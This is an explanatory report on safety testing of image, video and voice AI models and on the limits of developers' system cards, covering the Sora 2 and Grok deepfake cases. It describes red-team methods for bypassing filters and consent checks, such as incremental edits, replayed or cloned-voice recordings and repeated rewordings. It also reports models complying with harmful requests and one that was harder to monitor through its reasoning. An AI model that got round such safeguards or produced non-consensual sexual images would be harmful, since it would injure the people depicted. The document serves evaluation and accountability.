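Uploaded photographs are more dangerous because they supply the likeness of someone the model has never seen. To test them, the company needs adult volunteers who have agreed to this use of their pictures. Testers should expect requests for nudity, but innocently worded requests are harder to judge. "Put her in a bikini" is reasonable when a swimwear shop uploads its own model's photograph, but cruel when a student uploads a classmate's. A user can also shorten a skirt a little in each of five edits, so testers have to compare the last picture with the original.

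The rules usually depend on how old the person looks. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), for a video generator, describes tighter limits on anything made from an upload that seems to show a minor. A company can test the age estimate without making a sexual request, by using ordinary photographs of clothed children with their parents' permission. Errors near 18 matter most. If the classifier takes a 15-year-old for 19, she loses the extra protection, which is much more serious than a 25-year-old being unable to edit her own holiday picture because the classifier took her for 16.

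Where people can consent to appear in videos, testers should try to get past the consent check, for example by holding up a phone playing a recording of someone else. They should also check that withdrawing consent works. For custom voices, they should try a recording of the consent sentence in a cloned voice.

Testers then need to measure how well the prompt and output filters work, first separately and then together. Sound is particularly hard to filter. The classifier that cut off GPT-4o when it left its approved voice only had to allow a few voices. A video generator may produce any voice, and a filter that uses a transcript of the soundtrack can't identify the speaker's voice.

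### Missed harm and wrongly blocked requests

A stricter filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In a hypothetical example, an app receives 100,000 photo-editing requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts to undress someone.

| Filter setting | Fake nudes prevented | Fake nudes made | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 0.5% | 95 | 5 | About 500 |
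| Stricter: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 2% | 99 | 1 | About 2,000 |

The stricter setting prevents four more fake nudes but turns away about 1,500 more people with harmless requests, or 375 for each fake nude prevented. That seems worthwhile when the fake could follow someone for years and the wrongly blocked user loses a minute. It is less worthwhile if the same people keep getting blocked, such as dancers, swimwear designers or a charity making a leaflet about breast cancer. A developer complained in a forum post titled *API Issue* that OpenAI's output filter had blocked, as sexual, a picture of two women in leotards presenting a goth aerobics programme. According to the post's title, such requests always succeeded in ChatGPT.

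A better filter can produce fewer false positives without missing more harmful images. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material in images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's estimate that it would flag 48 percent fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. By that estimate, each flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse. The new classifier could still miss a few more children than the existing tool, so a developer should publish the number of abusive images each tool finds.

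### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with matching sound, on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation. It blocked uploads of videos and of photographs that realistically showed a person. It also blocked text requests for videos of public figures. A feature called cameo let people opt in to appearing in videos and control how others used their likeness.

To test its filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts through red teaming and ran them through a version of the model that tries to do whatever a user asks. OpenAI then graded the resulting videos and measured how well the filters separated the unsafe ones from the harmless ones.

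| Kind of video | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that broke the rules | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The filters sensibly missed fewer sexual videos when the videos used someone's likeness. But people who want a fake nude of a particular person can keep trying. If this filter were the only defence, and each attempt had an independent 1.6 percent chance of succeeding, someone who tried 50 wordings would have a 55 percent chance of getting at least one video. Suspending an account after several blocked attempts would help, but a test that scores each prompt separately doesn't measure that safeguard.

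The published results also included no score for impersonation or for attempts to cheat the cameo feature, although OpenAI named deception and unauthorised use of likeness as concerns.

Disputes over likeness began within weeks. The actor Bryan Cranston found that during the invitation-only phase, people had generated his voice and face without his consent. OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement on 20 October with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened safeguards for people who had not opted in. A few days earlier, it had paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful depictions. It also let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

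Cranston's case was a failure of the safeguards, and testers with a long list of living actors might have found it. King's case was different because OpenAI had chosen to allow videos of historical figures, so even a filter that enforced the company's rules perfectly would have let the videos of King through. To find and fix that bad rule before the launch, OpenAI would have had to show sample videos to families like King's and be willing to change it.

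Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, according to a note OpenAI added to its page about the card. OpenAI gives no reason in the note, so the closure is not evidence for or against the safety tests.

### Grok's image editing on X

Users of the social network X can summon Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, by replying to a post. In late December 2025, many began asking it to alter photographs of women, for example by replacing their clothes with a bikini, and Grok posted the results publicly. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, described "demeaning sexual deepfakes of real people, including children". Daisy Dixon, whose photographs users had repeatedly altered in this way, told the BBC she felt "humiliated", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

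AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, was one of two outside groups that tried to measure the scale of explicit image generation on Grok. It studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 percent of those people presented as women. About 2 percent appeared to be 18 or younger, and 6 percent were public figures.

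The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample so, allowing only for sampling error, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

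Age estimates are a larger source of error. AI Forensics used Google's Gemini model to make them, and slightly misjudging teenagers' ages could substantially change a 2 percent share. "Minimal attire" also includes pictures that the person in them might have wanted. Neither problem casts doubt on the basic finding, because even a small fraction of 3 million images would mean a great many victims.

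X first restricted image requests in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, then announced broader limits in mid-January. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. X also blocked the creation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only for users in places where such images are illegal.

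OpenAI released Sora 2 to a small group and blocked realistic photographs of people, whereas X let users give Grok photographs that strangers had posted and showed the results publicly. A tester could have found this fault in a minute with one photograph, so it was not a rare failure that testing could easily miss. Regulators have not published whether nobody tried such a request before launch or somebody did and the launch went ahead anyway.

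#### The official cases

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later. The investigation covered whether X had updated its assessment of the risk from illegal content before making a significant change to the service, as the Act requires. Ofcom researchers also planned to test X and Grok themselves in February and March, using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. This resembles the testing an independent assessor would do, but the public had already been using the product for two months.

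The case was still open as of the 14 October update to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had identified that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from pornography without making findings. It is now concentrating on illegal content, including whether X carried out a proper risk assessment for such content, but had made no finding on that question by the update. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

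The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. It set out to examine whether X had assessed and reported the risks of Grok's new features before deploying them. Both regulators have asked whether an assessment was missing, but opening a case does not establish that it was.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general opened an investigation. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports a separate investigation by Britain's data protection regulator.

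British law regulates AI models less strictly than social networks. The Online Safety Act mainly covers services where people share or search for content, so Ofcom may have no power over someone who makes a fake nude with a stand-alone chatbot and keeps it. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures are useful, but they are meant to stop such images from spreading on platforms after a model has made them.

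### OpenAI's image tests in 2026

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI released Images 2.6, which edits pictures more precisely and can animate them as GIFs. *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week across OpenAI's products. OpenAI's system card for the release covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance (evidence of where an image came from). Animation also needs testing, because a harmless photograph can become sexual once the person in it moves, and a filter that checked only the first frame would miss this.

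OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks, which cover the written request, the request together with any uploaded picture, and the finished image. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. With the Sunburst model, 1.09 percent of the prompts led to an unsafe image that a user would have seen, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0.

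For sexual prompts, the figure fell from 2.07 to 0.52 percent. The card does not give the number of prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 193, which would mean four unsafe images got through before and one now. With one failure in 193, the true rate on similar prompts could still be about 2.5 percent. If people made one such attempt for every 100,000 images they create (an invented rate), there would be 40,000 attempts a week. About 200 of them would succeed at a rate of 0.52 percent, or 1,000 at 2.5 percent. OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown to users were statistically significant.

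The score of zero for extremism is even less informative. Those percentages are consistent with a test of just 39 prompts, so the true failure rate could be as high as 7 percent.

The filters are especially important for sexual content. The safeguards blocked 89.1 percent of the sexual prompts and only 10.4 percent resulted in a safe picture, so a company that used the model with weaker filters could get very different results.

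The card lacks two other results that would help a reader judge the risk to real people. It gives no separate score for undressing people in photographs, because OpenAI groups "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and other subjects. It also has no test of harmless requests, which the Sora 2 card included.

### Do the marks survive?

OpenAI labels its images in two ways. It attaches C2PA metadata to the file to record which tool made it, and it uses Google DeepMind's SynthID to hide a pattern in the picture itself. Sora 2 also put a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos.

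Each mark can fail in ordinary use. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, and social networks often remove metadata when someone uploads a picture. Within about a week of Sora 2's launch, several websites offered to remove its visible watermark. A hidden pattern should survive better because copying the picture also copies the pattern, but heavy cropping or compression could damage it.

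A developer could test this cheaply. It could take 1,000 generated images, screenshot each one, crop it, send it through a messaging app and photograph it on a screen, then report how often its detector still recognised the image after each step. It should also run the detector on real photographs, because a false alarm could discredit genuine evidence of a crime. OpenAI's cards for Sora 2 and Images 2.5 don't report how often detection still worked after such steps.

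Even a watermark that nothing can remove solves only part of the problem. It can show that a video of a politician taking a bribe is fake, but it does much less to help a schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her, because they may already know it is fake.

### When the test itself is a crime

Testers can't ask a model for sexual images of children to see whether it refuses, because they commit a crime if it complies. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing such images is illegal in most of the world. British law also covers images made by AI, and a tester's good intentions do not make them legal.

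As a result, the UK government said in a paper on its proposed reform, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or check whether their fixes work. Offenders face no such restraint. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

In November 2025 ministers proposed a defence for "authorised testers", who could come from technology companies and child protection charities, according to CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025). Hanson (2025) extended the plan to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The defence became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The Act took effect on 29 June, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion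 Orders* (2026) by the law firm Kingsley Napley.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the Act gives a minister the power to permit relevant organisations to test for an appropriate purpose. The Act does not itself authorise any particular company, so a developer can't rely on the defence until regulations are in force and cover its work. The defence also doesn't oblige anyone to test. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quotes one response to the plan that called for a "mandatory duty" on developers to use it. That would make sense for any company whose image generator is open to the public, since the least careful developers are the least likely to volunteer.

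The same Act makes it a separate offence to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to make abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The government says this is aimed at offenders and will not criminalise AI developers.

In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess these images, including computer-generated ones that look just like photographs of a real child. Congress had created no equivalent defence for testers when Britain announced its plan. British authorisation would not protect a company's staff in California, so an American developer might have to run these tests with staff and computers in Britain.

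Developers rely on indirect tests instead. They can test the age classifier on ordinary pictures of children and the nudity filter on pictures of adults. They can also send forbidden written requests to the prompt filter with the image generator disconnected, so that a failure produces no image. These tests are useful, but they don't show whether the safeguards would catch a generated sexual image of a child. An age classifier that works well on school photographs may fail on the distorted or unusual images a generator produces, and nobody can lawfully collect the images it misses without special permission.

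Companies also try to keep abuse images out of training data and look for them in what users upload. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes comparing uploads with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images. Newly generated images have no stored hash, so OpenAI also used a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, to look for new material. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers that do this and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous tests.

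OpenAI's new classifier is an exception. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives American companies' reports of abuse material, helped train and evaluate it, and OpenAI published a model card with the results. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed this as rare openness in the field. Reviewers at fal, an outside company that hosts image generators, confirmed that 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unknown abuse material. SafetyKit, another outside company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

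Those figures measure how well the classifier recognises abuse, not how often OpenAI's own image generator would produce it for someone who got past the prompt filter. An authorised tester could measure that by running the generator in a secure room, logging the output filter's decisions and reporting only the counts. The images could be deleted as soon as a trained reviewer had checked them.

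## What system cards disclose and how far a reader can rely on them

Most of what the public knows about safety tests on multimodal models comes from documents written by the developers. These documents grew out of much shorter ones called model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), with examples for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. The cards were meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). Mitchell and colleagues wanted people to be able to compare models before choosing one. They also asked developers to report results by group and by combinations of groups, so that a good overall score could not hide poor results for, say, older women with dark skin.

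*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine sections of the original model card, which include intended use, training data and ethical considerations. System cards added information about the safeguards in a finished product and the decision to release it, which none of these sections specifically covers. In its card for GPT-4o, for example, OpenAI described the filter that cut off copied voices and gave the risk ratings that its Safety Advisory Group recommended.

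A card's title is a poor guide to its contents. Google publishes "model cards" that cover catastrophic risks, and xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a "model card" on the first page. Anthropic made the same mistake in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, then corrected it.

### What a card is for

A system card can help customers decide whether a model suits them. It can also set out the evidence behind a release, fulfil a promise or legal duty to publish, and give outsiders specific claims to check. A card that serves one of these purposes well may be useless for another.

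Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) has some useful information for a hospital that wants an app to interpret for patients. It warns that the translating voice can shift after a long pause and that the model may have trouble detecting the language of someone with a non-native accent. But the card has no safety scores, so a researcher who doubts that the model is safe has no results to check. xAI says the primary purpose of its Grok 4.5 card is to detail the model's capabilities and show "where this model is most useful", which suits a customer better than someone asking whether xAI should have released the model.

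OpenAI presented the GPT-4o card as consistent with its voluntary commitments to the White House. A promise to publish is fairly easy to keep, since a developer can publish a card without giving the number of test cases. A card is also an incomplete record of the release decision. In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI reports what its Safety Advisory Group concluded about catastrophic risks, but not whether anyone disagreed or which result came closest to changing the decision.

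### Questions to ask about a score

In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports a "violation rate" of 0.00 for harmful requests in chat. Readers need more information to interpret this figure.

- Which version did xAI test? It used the released version unless it says otherwise. Its outside evaluators had only an early snapshot.
- Were the safeguards on? The score is for the underlying model. xAI describes an input filter for chemical and biological requests separately.
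- How many cases were there? xAI used "several thousand" prompts in six languages. If there were 3,000, the model could have failed 14 times and the score would still round to 0.00.
- How did xAI choose them? It reused an internal test from Grok 4. Each case is a single message, so the test does not cover a user who wears the model down over an hour.
- Who scored the answers? Another AI model judged whether Grok had helped or refused. xAI does not report how often a person would have agreed.
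- What is the comparison? The card gives no earlier model's score on this test.
- What score would have stopped the release? The card doesn't give one.

The score of 0.00 is therefore good evidence that Grok 4.20 refuses blunt written requests for harmful help, but weak evidence about anything else. On AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment, the same model had a violation rate of 0.30. xAI's summary that Grok "refuses most requests" is true, but few people would consider a model safe if it assisted with three in ten malicious tasks.

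### OpenAI's voice cards in 2024 and 2026

OpenAI's reporting on voice has changed. The GPT-4o system card is more than 20 pages long, and the GPT-Live card is five.

| Question | GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-Live, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | An early version and the released one, for speaker identification and traits | GPT-Live-1 and the mini model; no snapshot named |
| With safeguards? | OpenAI tested the voice filter separately | Handover to the background model was on; the card does not say whether the filters were |
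| How many cases? | Given for hacking (172 tasks) and persuasion, but not for voice safety | Not given |
| Chosen how? | Text prompts read aloud, and red teamers' findings | Recordings that older models had handled poorly, and prompts written from policies |
| Scored by whom? | Programs, people or both | Not given |
| Compared with what? | The early version, or the same test in text | The previous voice mode |
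| What would have stopped release? | A "high" catastrophic risk that safeguards could not reduce; nothing for voice hazards | Not given |
| Who did the red teaming? | More than 100 outsiders, speaking 45 languages, over about four months | Staff and outsiders "across languages", in three rounds |

The tests designed for voice were an improvement on old prompts read aloud. But the GPT-Live card doesn't give the number of external red teamers, the languages they spoke or the hours they spent, so readers can't tell how much external testing was done. The GPT-4o card also omits the hours, but it gives the number of people in each phase.

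OpenAI also stopped publishing some of its earlier measurements. Its 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave scores for identifying speakers, guessing at their traits, handling different accents and refusing needlessly. Red teamers tested GPT-Live on speaker identification and sensitive traits, but its card has no score for either, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it does better or worse than the 84 percent GPT-4o scored on traits. The GPT-Live card also has no score for needless refusals.

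The card also does not disclose whether OpenAI trained GPT-Live on the real recordings, which users had shared to help improve OpenAI's models. If it did, that training may explain why the model did well on them. OpenAI did better two months later with GPT-6 Astra. For one set of tests, which used prompts designed to get round refusals, it generated half the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. It also gave margins of error.

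The numbers missing from the GPT-Live card would have added perhaps half a page, though a short card does have advantages. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards containing roughly 476,000 words, about 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. They also found that developers often test different things, or run the same test under different conditions, so even someone who reads every card can't easily compare the models.

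### What other developers publish about sound and images

Google and xAI publish less than OpenAI about the safety of speech and images, at least in four cards from 2026. Three are from Google DeepMind. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) covers a voice model that also accepts video, *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) covers a model that makes and edits videos with sound, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) covers one that accepts sound and video but answers in text. The fourth covers xAI's Grok 4.20, which accepts images and, in xAI's apps, can generate them through a separate tool, Grok Imagine.

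| Model | Takes in | Produces | Safety scores for sound | Safety scores for images or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, March | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, text | None | None |
| Grok 4.20, April | Images, text | Text, and images through a tool | Not applicable | None |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May | Audio, images, video, text | Video with sound | None | None |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | Audio, images, video, text | Text | None | Change since the previous model only |

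Google publishes capability scores for Flash Live, including 95.9 percent on a test of reasoning about speech that an outside company ran. For risks and safeguards, Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Gemini 3 Pro accepts sound but answers only in text, and the card's safety table has no row for audio. Readers therefore can't use the card's test results to judge whether Flash Live might copy a caller's voice.

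Such references can form a chain. To find out how Google evaluated the safety of Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reader has to turn to the card for 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers to the card for 3.6 Flash.

Google also gives its automated safety results only as differences. Gemini 3.8 Flash did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor on safety in multiple languages. That could mean unsafe answers rose from 1 to 6.4 percent, a more than sixfold increase, or from 30 to 35.4 percent, a modest increase in a rate that was already alarming. Google's staff checked the losses and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This may well be right, but a reader can't judge it without the rates.

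Google reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash "satisfied required launch thresholds" for child safety that its expert teams had developed. Nothing else in these four cards comes as close to a score that could have stopped a release. Google does not publish the thresholds, but it can evidently set them, and it could also set thresholds for copied voices.

Omni Flash was available in the Gemini app and on YouTube when Google published the model's card in May. Google disclosed that the model could change what people say in a video, and said it was restricting this ability until it better understood the risks. The card also lists filters and a hidden watermark but does not report how often they fail. OpenAI's earlier card for Sora 2 reported how often its filters missed unsafe videos and blocked harmless ones. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, includes separate cards for two newer products, Gemini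 3.8 Audio and Omni 1.2 Flash.

xAI's omission is harder to excuse. It published the Grok 4.20 card on 7 April 2026, less than three months after X restricted the editing of photographs of real people. The card reports that the model had become much better at reading scientific figures, answering 66 percent of questions correctly compared with Grok 4's 29 percent. It has no safety results for photographs that users upload or for pictures that Grok Imagine produces. xAI also gave outsiders an early snapshot to test, but it did not name them, and they focused on catastrophic risks.

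Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card includes a score on MMMU-Pro, which uses questions about images to measure ability, not safety. The company has been thorough in its evaluations related to weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten biological and chemical evaluations in the card for Claude Opus 4, including virology questions with images, and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

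#### Cards that change

Developers sometimes correct scores after publishing a card, so a reader also needs to know which edition a number came from. Anthropic keeps a log of changes at the front of its cards. In September 2025 it corrected scores in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, four weeks after publishing the right ones in another document. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after publishing them, because it had set up the test wrongly. Both developers deserve some credit for logging these changes, since they could easily have replaced the scores without saying so.

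Without a change log, a reader may misinterpret an edit to a model card. An earlier edition, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, warned that the translating voice might "change gender", but the August edition omits those words. Google may have fixed the fault or just shortened the sentence.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the best existing models. It made related promises under a G7 code later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 2 April 2025, Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming".

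A six-page card followed on 16 April. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after making the family generally available. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) adds that Google published such reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had gone back on its commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the documentation "meager".

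Google's explanation would be reasonable for a trial in which a few hundred people used a model that might change the next week. It is much weaker for a model that the public could already use, because calling it a preview does not protect anyone. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a later edition of the card, names the exact versions behind its performance scores, which shows that Google could document a model that was still changing. The delay does not show that Google had skipped any tests, but for three weeks people outside the company had almost no way to tell whether it had.

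The longer report came in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish reports on a fixed timetable, and to name outside testers and the dates of their work. In response to the criticism, Google defended its record but also confirmed, after earlier declining to do so, that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5.

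Google's timing has since improved. It published the Gemini 3 Pro card in the same month as the model and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card in the week of launch. California now requires large developers to publish by the time of release.

Other companies have also published cards late or not at all. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web searches, weeks after releasing the tool. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, but xAI launched the model in July. OpenAI announced that it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks.

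The argument that a less capable model is unlikely to be more dangerous is acceptable for weapons, where the most capable model is usually the most dangerous, but it fails for speech and images. GPT-Live is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, yet it can talk to a lonely person for hours in a human-sounding voice. Google similarly reasoned that Flash Live was unlikely to reach dangerous levels of ability because it was less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a good reason not to repeat an expensive test of hacking skills, but it is irrelevant to whether the model might imitate someone.

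### Attempts to set a standard

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14.

Some of that fall occurred because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and required more detail for several of them. But companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the index, reports that 30 percent of the companies the centre contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent a year earlier.

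Companies usually published plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and the GPT-Live card has the same gap. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company could earn points for fully reporting poor safety results, such as an image generator that undresses people in a tenth of attempts.

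Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 companies publish about their models' effects after release. The review drew on more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Partnership on AI found uneven progress and warned that companies increasingly disclose information in private under both voluntary commitments and recent laws. A parent choosing a voice assistant can't read a confidential report, though a regulator may be able to act on it.

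*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist of what a card should report about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A card earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The designers graded several existing cards to make sure the wording was clear. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then applied the checklist to three cards from spring 2025. Developers had written these cards before the checklist existed, so the results reflect their usual reporting habits, not their willingness to follow a standard.

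A checklist of this kind can show whether the developer described a test properly, but not whether the test was any good. That would still be a large improvement for voice. A version for speech would need to cover details that a written test doesn't have, such as how many people spoke, whether their voices were synthetic and whether the grader listened to the answer or read a transcript.

#### Results before and after safeguards

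*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish two sets of results showing what a model can do, one without safeguards and one with them. It found that most companies reported only one set.

They illustrated the problem with four models. Since they could not get versions without safeguards, they estimated each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

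| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

Readers need both a model's knowledge score and its compliance rate to judge its risk. GPT-4o and o1 would seem equally risky to someone who saw only the knowledge scores. Compliance rates alone would also make o1 seem as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although someone who got past o1's refusals would gain access to much more knowledge than Gemini could provide. Bowen and colleagues chose their danger thresholds arbitrarily, so their results do not show that GPT-4o was too dangerous to release.

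For copied voices in GPT-4o, OpenAI published only the share of departures from the approved voice that its classifier caught. It did not publish how often the model departs from that voice or how often a listener hears it happen. Its ChatGPT Images 2.5 card came closer to giving the equivalent figures for images, because it separated requests that the safeguards blocked from those that led to a safe image anyway.

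Developers may worry that publishing what a model can do without safeguards would advertise it to criminals. Bowen and colleagues suggest that developers at least disclose whether the model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, which would avoid most of this risk. Government institutes would get access to the model without safeguards and could check the developer's claim.

### Why admissions deserve more trust than reassurances

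One reason not to rely on system cards is that the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, writes the summary, and may have the final say over what it quotes from outside assessors. Google, for example, writes that red teaming of Gemini 3.8 Flash "found no egregious concerns", but gives no figures that would let a reader check this. People harmed by a model are also the least likely to read its card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* reports a concern that the format may suit specialists and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

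But the same cards contain results that the developers had reason to hide. OpenAI reported GPT-Live-1's lower score on emotional reliance, and Google reported the decline in multilingual safety. xAI reported that when the deploying business's instructions encourage misuse, Grok 4.20 commits violations 32 percent of the time, up from 20 percent for Grok 4.1. A company gains nothing by inventing such a result, so a reader can give it more weight than a good score from the same card. Much of the criticism of these models, including this report's criticism of GPT-Live, would have been impossible if OpenAI had published nothing.

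Disclosing a weakness can bring a developer critical coverage, though. In the Astra card, OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor. The next day, Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, focused on that disclosure under a headline calling the model controversial. The article was fair, and system cards are partly meant to help people ask such questions. But a rival that had never run the test would have had no such result to disclose. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low transparency score but have little incentive to earn a high one. Five of the biggest, including OpenAI and Google, finished in the middle of their index.
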